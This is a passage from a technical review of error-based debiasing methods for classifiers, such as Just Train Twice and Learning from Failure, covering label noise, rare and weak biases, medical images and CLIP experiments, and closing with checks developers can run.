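$$R_{\max} \le \max\left\{3\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon},\; \frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\right\},$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\varepsilon}$ is the loss that DORO minimises, $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share of the data, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared loss. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is $1.2\sigma$ for a group with a quarter of the data but $38\sigma$ for one with 0.8%. The limit on the squared loss already implies that the smaller group's average loss cannot exceed $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about $11\sigma$, so the guarantee adds nothing. At this setting, it is informative only when the smallest group has more than about 9% of the data.

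*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence. The algorithm's rule for discarding examples can fail even on a problem as simple as estimating an average from contaminated data.

### Using uncertainty instead of errors

The entropy-based method in the noise experiments avoids comparing predictions with labels when it decides which examples to emphasise:

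1. Train a biased model, and after a warm-up period keep only examples with low losses, which should mostly be bias-aligned and correctly labelled.
2. Calculate the entropy of its prediction for each example, $H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$. Sample examples in proportion to their entropy.
3. Train the final model on these samples with a loss that resists wrong labels.

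Using generalised cross-entropy in the third step gave the best results. Zhang and Sabuncu originally designed the loss for this purpose, training with noisy labels.

Suppose someone has labelled a camel in the desert "horse". The biased model confidently predicts "camel", so the entropy is low and the wrong label gets little emphasis. For a camel in a forest, the model should be less certain. With two labels, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 prediction has 0.056, so the method would sample the uncertain example about 12 times as often.

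The method therefore assumes that bias-conflicting examples make the biased model uncertain. The model in the 10,000-example case would not be uncertain, because it would follow the bias attribute as confidently on the 100 bias-conflicting examples as on the rest. The method needs a model that has also learned something about the task, or one that is less certain when the combination of class and bias attribute is unfamiliar. A blurred photograph can also make the model uncertain, so excluding low-entropy examples helps to remove wrong labels but not hard examples.

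### Borrowing a test for wrong labels

Jung and colleagues use *self-influence*, a standard way to find mislabelled examples. It estimates how much the loss on an example would increase if the model had trained without it:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{self}}(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta),$$

where $\nabla_\theta \ell$ is the gradient of the loss on example $z$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. A high value means that the other examples give little support for the label.

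When applied directly, self-influence identified bias-conflicting examples with a precision mostly below 25%. Jung and colleagues explain that a seagull photographed in a desert still looks like other seagulls, so a trained network has learned features that support the seagull label. They therefore calculate self-influence after only five epochs, using a network trained with generalised cross-entropy to keep it biased.

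To compare the two versions, they selected as many examples as there were bias-conflicting ones, so precision and recall were equal. When 0.5% of the data was bias-conflicting, the modified version raised both from 32% to 92% on the coloured digits but lowered them from 63% to 38% on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

The final procedure ranks the examples in each class, takes the top 100, repeats this with three networks, and keeps the examples that all three selected. Recall in this table follows from the published precision and the size of the Corrupted CIFAR-10 training set, about 45,000 images:

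| Bias-conflicting share | Images selected | Precision | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 202 | 45.6% | 41% |
| 1% | 267 | 68.2% | 40% |
| 2% | 388 | 86.1% | 37% |
| 5% | 430 | 96.6% | 18% |

On Waterbirds, precision was 64%, compared with 46% for the reconstructed Just Train Twice error set. Ranking each class separately prevents the rarer class from filling the selection, which removes one cause of false positives in Just Train Twice. Fine-tuning an ordinary network on the selected images and random batches of the remaining images raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%.

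Jung and colleagues themselves say, though, that wrong labels conflict more strongly with what a model has learned than bias-conflicting examples do. In the 10,000-example case with equal classes, each class contains 99 bias-aligned examples with the wrong label, so the top 100 in each class could consist almost entirely of these.

### Anomalies and held-out mistakes

Bias-conflicting examples may also stand out from the rest of their class. Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues (2024), in *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection*, train a deliberately biased network and fit a separate anomaly detector to each class, using the examples the network classified correctly. The detector learns where most of the class lies in the network's feature space and flags examples outside that region. Their method, MoDAD, assumes that most of the data is bias-aligned, typically at least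 95%. It still depends on the network's errors, because it flags about half as many examples in each class as the network misclassified.

MoDAD's reported F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, was 0.70 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.42 for Just Train Twice. It was 0.75 on BFFHQ and ranged from 0.68 to 0.81 on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

Better identification sometimes made little difference. Replacing only the identification step with Just Train Twice lowered accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 68.3% to 61.1% on BFFHQ, but only from 89.4% to 87.9% on Waterbirds.

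MoDAD and outlier-aware training use nearly the same signal, an example's distance from its class, in opposite ways. In outlier-aware training, Chen and colleagues treat distant examples as possible annotation errors and reduce their influence, while in MoDAD, Pastore and colleagues treat them as counterexamples to the bias and increase it. MoDAD's deliberately biased network should make counterexamples stand out more, but a sparrow mislabelled "waterbird" will also look unusual beside the waterbirds. Choosing between the two methods requires some idea of whether wrong labels or counterexamples are more common.

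Held-out mistakes can mean either thing too. *Discovering environments with XRM* tests each training image on a network that did not train on it, which prevents the network from hiding its bias by memorising rare examples. If that network gives its predicted label a probability $p$, the method substitutes it for a different recorded label with probability

$$\frac{np-1}{n-1}$$

for $n$ classes. With two classes, this is 80% when $p = 0.9$ and zero when $p = 0.5$. Uncertain mistakes therefore rarely change a label, which gives some protection against blurred or ambiguous images.

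On Waterbirds, XRM changed labels almost only in the two bias-conflicting groups. However, the paper notes that CrossSplit, a method for training with noisy labels, treats confident held-out mistakes as signs of a wrong label. Replacing the label would correct an error if the label is wrong, but would amplify the bias if the example is a counterexample to it. XRM selects the networks that change the most labels, so correcting wrong labels would also make a network more likely to be selected.

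All four signals depend on an assumption about what makes an example unusual. Only the entropy method is designed to separate mislabelled examples from counterexamples, and it can still confuse counterexamples with hard examples. Chen and colleagues identified the cause of particular errors by reading the examples.

### Hard examples when there is no bias

Some of Jung and colleagues' experiments indicate what happens when hard examples dominate. They weakened the bias in Corrupted CIFAR-10 until the type of image damage was unrelated to the object:

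| Bias-conflicting share | Standard training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| 30% | 65.6% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 60.4% |
| 90% (no correlation) | 76.0% | 63.4% |

In the last row, the damage gives no information about the object, so a high loss cannot be evidence of this bias. Learning from Failure still emphasised images with high losses and dropped nearly 13 points. Jung and colleagues' own method dropped only 2.5 points when they applied it to the ordinary network. Someone who does not know whether a dataset is biased therefore risks making a good classifier considerably worse.

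### Wrong labels in the validation set

Label noise also affects the scores researchers use to choose between methods. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) found that wrong labels in either training or test data distort measures of how well a model works for different groups, such as whether its predicted probabilities are equally reliable for each. The effect was particularly large for minority groups and persisted with training algorithms designed for noisy labels.

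Worst-group accuracy is especially vulnerable to label errors because groups are defined by both the label and the bias attribute, so a wrong label on a bias-aligned example moves it into a bias-conflicting group. If a validation set had the same composition as the 10,000-example case, with classes of equal size, each recorded bias-conflicting group would contain 49 genuine counterexamples and 99 mislabelled bias-aligned examples. A classifier that always identified the true class would score 33% on that group, while one that always predicted the opposite of the bias would score 100%.

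## Real datasets: weak, rare and unlisted biases

In most datasets used to test error-based debiasing, every example has a bias attribute whose value is associated with some label. For instance, every Waterbirds image has a background, and every coloured digit has a colour. In ordinary data, a misleading cue may be absent from most examples or only slightly predictive, and it may not be recorded.

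### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure a bias in two parts. The *magnitude* is how much one value of the bias attribute, such as a water background, changes the distribution of labels. For a value $a$, it is

$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of all examples with label $y$ and $P(y \mid a)$ is the share among examples with value $a$. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it is zero if $a$ gives no information about the label. The *prevalence* is the share of examples with a value whose magnitude exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

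$$\mathrm{Prv} = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a).$$

Examples without any such value are *bias-neutral*. They neither agree nor conflict with the bias.

With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a bias prevalence of 1 in the usual benchmarks. It was 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of web photographs in which skateboards are associated with men, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in the COMPAS reoffending data. Bias magnitudes were also generally lower in the real datasets.

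The group counts for four familiar datasets give a similar picture (magnitudes calculated with natural logarithms):

| Dataset | Value of the bias attribute | Magnitude | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water background | 0.96 | 26% |
| Waterbirds | Land background | 0.43 | 74% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Man | 0.18 | about 42% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Woman | 0.03 | about 58% |
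| MultiNLI | Negation word | 0.41 | 7% |
| MultiNLI | No negation word | 0.003 | 93% |
| CivilComments | Mentions an identity | 0.01 | about 40% |
| CivilComments | Mentions none | 0.01 | about 60% |

At the same threshold, prevalence is 100% on Waterbirds, about 42% on CelebA, 7% on MultiNLI and zero on CivilComments, although a single identity in CivilComments could be more predictive than the eight together. These datasets often appear in the same results table, but only Waterbirds has a bias that is both strong and present throughout the dataset.

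Kuang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence. Suppose a cue is present in a share $s$ of the examples and raises the probability of some label by $\rho_+$. The average over all examples must equal the label's overall frequency, so the cue's absence lowers that probability by

$$\rho_- = \frac{s}{1-s}\,\rho_+.$$

If a cue appears in 8% of examples and its presence raises the probability of a label 40 points above the label's overall rate, its absence lowers that probability by only 3.5 points. They prove that the cue's presence and absence can both be strongly biased only if the cue and the label are about equally common. When both are rare, the absence of the cue gives almost no information about the label.

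This explains why a rare cue produces many neutral examples, but it doesn't show that misleading cues are usually rare. The evidence for that comes from a few datasets, each with one chosen pair of attributes. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that gender and heavy make-up in CelebA, also a real dataset, look much like the artificial benchmarks. Prevalence also describes only one attribute at a time, so if a dataset has many rare cues, most of its examples could contain at least one.

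### How neutral examples affect the first model

Suppose 8% of 10,000 examples have a misleading cue, and the cue points to the right label in 95% of those. This gives 760 bias-aligned examples, 40 bias-conflicting ones and 9,200 neutral ones. If the first model misclassifies every bias-conflicting example and 10% of the neutral ones, it makes 960 errors. Just Train Twice would upweight all of them, although only 40 (4%) are related to the bias.

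Learning from Failure has a different problem. Its biased network cannot use the cue on neutral examples, so it has to learn the real task from them. Once it does, its loss on those examples is low and the method gives them little weight. The second network therefore trains mainly on the other examples, although the neutral ones are the best source of information about the task. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that neutral images did receive too little weight.

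### Results with weak and rare biases

They then changed the bias in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes. In the strong, common version, each of ten colours or types of image damage goes with one class 98% of the time. In the strong, rare version, only one of the ten does. In the weak version, all ten do, but only 50% of the time. The last version has no bias. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test data, and the "modified" columns add the paper's own remedy:

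| Training data | Digits, standard training | Digits, Learning from Failure | Digits, modified | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, Learning from Failure | CIFAR-10, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, common bias | 53.38% | 64.59% | 68.00% | 35.43% | 39.04% | 41.55% |
| Strong, rare bias | 89.82% | 63.35% | 89.12% | 65.05% | 54.15% | 63.06% |
| Weak bias | 91.73% | 69.74% | 91.15% | 64.29% | 55.44% | 62.78% |
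| No bias | 94.14% | 70.19% | 93.18% | 67.91% | 52.04% | 57.29% |

Learning from Failure helped only when the bias was both strong and common. Otherwise it lowered accuracy by 9 to 26 points. With the rare bias, it also did worse on the bias-conflicting digits, where it was meant to improve accuracy, scoring 57.98% compared with 85.25% for standard training. Three related methods had lower average accuracy than standard training in all the same conditions.

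The paper calls the weak version "low prevalence", which does not fit its own definition. A colour that matches its digit half the time has a magnitude of about 0.37, well above the 0.1 threshold used for COCO and COMPAS, and every image has such a colour. The weak version therefore tests a weak bias that is present in every image, and only the strong, rare version tests the effect of neutral examples.

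Debiasing can also lower accuracy on bias-aligned examples, and average accuracy can hide this. On the digit dataset with the rare bias, adding BiasEnsemble to Learning from Failure raised average accuracy to 82.33%. But accuracy on bias-aligned digits was 57.65%, compared with 99.32% for standard training, and varied widely between runs. These digits are a tiny part of the balanced test set, so the drop barely affects the average.

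### Hiding the task from the first model

The remedy, *Debias in Destruction*, damages the features the task depends on before the first model sees them. For most image datasets, Kuang and colleagues cut each training image into patches and shuffle them, which destroys the shape of a digit but keeps its background colour. For hair colour in CelebA, they convert the images to greyscale, and for text they shuffle the words. The second model still trains on the original data.

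A user needs to know which features define the task, but not what the bias is. However, the damage to the input must remove those features while leaving the bias detectable. Shuffling patches would probably also hide a bias that depends on shape, such as the cow beside a country car in UrbanCars. Shuffling words leaves insults intact, so a model could still learn a good deal about toxicity from the shuffled comments.

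When bias was weak, rare or absent, the modified method mostly returned average accuracy to about the level of standard training or slightly below it. It prevented damage more than it removed bias. In the one clear exception, accuracy on bias-conflicting digits under the rare bias reached 90.54%, five percentage points above standard training.

The choice of damage also mattered. For the rare bias in Corrupted CIFAR-10, shuffling patches of size 8 raised average accuracy from 54.15% to 63.06%. The eight other settings and kinds of damage gave accuracies between 50.94% and 55.76%. Without unbiased test data, a user would have trouble finding the setting that worked.

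Kuang and colleagues also applied the remedy to Just Train Twice. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Just Train Twice, modified | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.0% | 65.3% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 73.1% | 81.6% | 91.5% |
| MultiNLI | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 50.9% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.2% |

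Modifying the method helped on all four datasets. The 31% for standard training on Waterbirds is far below the 60–85% in earlier experiments, so the gain there looks larger than it should. The MultiNLI results fit the prediction about rare biases, since Just Train Twice lowered worst-group accuracy and the modified version still scored slightly below standard training.

On CivilComments, Just Train Twice gained nearly nine points even though identities barely predict toxicity. Class balance is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues' error set there was almost entirely toxic comments, and upweighting them can help the weakest groups whether or not a bias caused the errors.

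### Chest X-rays

These methods suit medical images because hospitals rarely record everything that might mislead a model. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested Just Train Twice, Lahoti and colleagues' adversarial reweighting and several other methods on about 599,000 X-rays from Boston and Stanford. The models predicted whether an X-ray showed no disease, a fracture or a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The researchers defined groups by race and ethnicity, sex, and age.

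No method beat a simple baseline that samples the demographic groups equally. Just Train Twice and adversarial reweighting seemed to produce worse models, with less accurate probabilities. All the models did much worse on older patients. The paper only plots the results for each group, so it gives no exact gains and losses.

Upweighting errors can distort a model's probabilities. Only 1.68% of the Boston X-rays are labelled as showing a fracture. If the first model missed all of these and made no other errors, counting each one 50 times, the highest setting tested, would raise their share of the training weight to 46%. The second model would then learn to give patients a fracture probability of nearly one half on average, and a doctor who relied on its probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk.

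Yang and colleagues had found that Just Train Twice beat standard training by 19 points on the Stanford dataset, CheXpert. The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different measures. Yang and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy, which can rise when a model predicts a rare condition more readily. Zhang and colleagues chose models by AUC, which does not change if a model raises everyone's score by the same amount. The search settings they listed also varied the number of copies of each misclassified example but not the length of the first training run, even though that length strongly affected results on Waterbirds.

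Wrong labels are another problem. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and when a radiologist reread 1,200 reports labelled "No Finding", only 64.1% of the labels were right. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. Just Train Twice would upweight a mislabelled X-ray whenever the first model correctly detected disease in it, and this would happen most often in the age group where the models already did worst.

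### Skin lesions and other medical images

Learning from Failure had a small benefit on a dataset of 16,012 skin images. Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasify*, grouped the images by three lesion classes and by lighter or darker skin:

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.90% | 36.73% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.61% | 42.17% |
| Group DRO | 77.12% | 56.12% |
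| Debiasify | 82.69% | 59.18% |

Worst-group accuracy rose by more than five points and average accuracy hardly changed, but the method still misclassified most of the worst group. Group DRO, which had skin-tone labels, gained 19 points. Worst-group and average accuracy are not enough to determine whether another group lost accuracy, or whether skin tone or a rare class made the worst group difficult. In the same paper, Learning from Failure lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.34% to 60.00%.

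More recent medical work suggests that information about likely groups helps even when a method already uses the errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, trained models to estimate attributes such as age and image quality from the images, using a small labelled sample to correct the estimates. Giving these estimates to Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 73.2% on retinal photographs, from 27.6% to 41.0% on skin lesions, and from 61.5% to 66.9% on chest X-rays. On the X-rays, accuracy averaged over the classes fell from 81.0% to 78.6%. The comparison leaves out standard training, so it does not measure how much using the errors helps.

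### A cue missing from the records

Comparing standard demographic groups would not reveal every problem in these images. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested simple classifiers on the features of large medical image models. Most models did well on patients with a small pneumothorax and a tube, but none did better than random guessing on those without a tube. Detection matters more in the second group because those patients may not have been treated yet.

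CheXpert does not record chest tubes, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a tube detector on a small set of labelled images, applied it to the remaining frontal X-rays and discarded the uncertain cases. The detector's AUC was 0.84 on 60 test images. The researchers could do this only because they already suspected that the tubes were a source of bias.

### Pretrained image and language models

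A large pretrained model might make too few training errors for these methods to work, or errors of a different kind. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, tested this on CLIP. They kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features. ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 are a smaller and a larger version of CLIP's image network:

| Network | Dataset | Standard training, worst group | Just Train Twice, worst group | Standard training, average | Just Train Twice, average |
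|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 7.9% | 61.7% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 11.9% | 60.2% | 94.7% | 79.9% |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 75.4% | 78.5% | 94.4% | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 53.3% | 44.0% | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 65.9% | 83.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 28.3% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaShift | 84.6% | 91.2% | 96.7% | 94.2% |
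| ViT-L/14 | Living-17 | 84.0% | 78.7% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and cats usually appear indoors and dogs outdoors. In Living-17, the groups are types of animal within a broader class, such as sloth bears among bears, and some types are rare in the training data. Just Train Twice improved performance on the worst group in the three datasets with a known background or gender bias, but reduced it on Living-17 with both networks. A model may misclassify a rare type of bear because it has seen few examples, even when there is no misleading cue.

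The gains also depend on the baseline. CLIP can classify images without further training by comparing them with the class names. On MetaShift, this method's worst-group accuracy was 86.2% with the smaller network and 93.2% with the larger one, both higher than with Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, it was 54.2% with the smaller network, so ordinary training on the dataset had caused much of the failure that Just Train Twice then corrected.

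CLIP's classifier still made many errors. With the smaller network, the Waterbirds error set contained 78.6% of the waterbirds on land, the worst group, and these made up 24.1% of the set. That implies about 183 errors, 44 of them from the worst group, which is similar to the original error set.

Zhu and colleagues' own method also hides the task from the first model. If the rows of $Z$ are CLIP's text representations of the class names, they multiply each image's features by

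$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z,$$

which removes everything that lies in the directions of the class names. The first classifier has to predict the label from what remains, such as the background. They also correct it for unequal class sizes, so that fewer errors come merely from a rare class. The share of worst-group images in the Waterbirds error set rose to 44.3%.

With the smaller network, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA. The scores were 81.6% and 70.0% without the projection, and 86.8% and 91.5% with true group labels. A better error set therefore helped a lot on CelebA but little on Waterbirds, where most of the improvement came from how the second classifier balanced the estimated groups. Zhu and colleagues chose models by worst-group validation accuracy on all these datasets except BAR, so those results still depend on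 group labels.

These experiments trained small classifiers on fixed features, so the results may not carry over to a language model whose parameters all change during fine-tuning. Kuang and colleagues' text results come from BERT, which is small by current standards. Reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, would raise another difficulty because people often disagree about answers. A pair that the model gets wrong could reflect an unusual opinion as easily as a bias towards, say, longer answers, and upweighting such pairs could teach the model one person's taste.

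### Checks for a developer who does not know the bias

Some useful checks require only the task labels. A developer can start by counting the errors in each class. On Waterbirds, this count alone would have suggested that a rare class was part of the problem. The developer can then compare misclassified and correctly classified examples within each class, so that differences between classes do not hide other differences.

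The next step is to find out what the errors have in common. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers used an algorithm to find groups of X-rays, then checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in each. Pacemakers were a defining feature of one of the groups where the model performed worst, although only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations. The method still depended on the researchers guessing that objects such as pacemakers might be relevant and annotating them.

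Automatic descriptions of a model's errors can help, but they may miss a known problem. Kuang and colleagues tried B2T, which looks for keywords associated with those errors, on CelebA. Blond men are the least accurately classified group, so "actor" should stand out among misclassified blond faces, but it scored only 0.125. "Actress" scored 2.188 for the other hair colours. Hiding the task from the first model raised the scores only slightly, to 0.188 and 2.297.

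Someone should also inspect a sample of the errors, since they may include examples planted by an attacker as well as wrong labels. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that methods of this kind cannot distinguish planted examples from genuine minority ones. In one case, amplifying both raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%.

Repeating the procedure with several stopping points is also useful. Very short runs help little because, as *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) notes, the error set approaches the whole training set. With longer runs, a developer can compare the size of each error set, its class mix and how many examples it shares with the others. If different stopping points improve different groups, as on UrbanCars, the errors probably have several causes. Stable results are weaker evidence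 of a single bias, because a rare class or a set of wrong labels could dominate the errors every time.

A developer can test whether the particular errors matter by replacing each one with a random example from the same class and retraining the second model. If the retrained model does just as well, class balance probably accounts for most of the benefit. This test doesn't require group labels, unlike Liu and colleagues' version, which kept the groups fixed.

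A developer also needs to compare the final model with standard training and class balancing, tuning each with the same effort. Otherwise, they might not notice a drop like the 24 points that Learning from Failure lost on unbiased digits.

That comparison should include groups not used for tuning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the good scores came partly from tuning on the same groups used for testing. A team building an X-ray model could tune it on groups defined by sex, then test it by age, by hospital and by whether the patient has a chest tube. Someone would first have to label the chest tubes.
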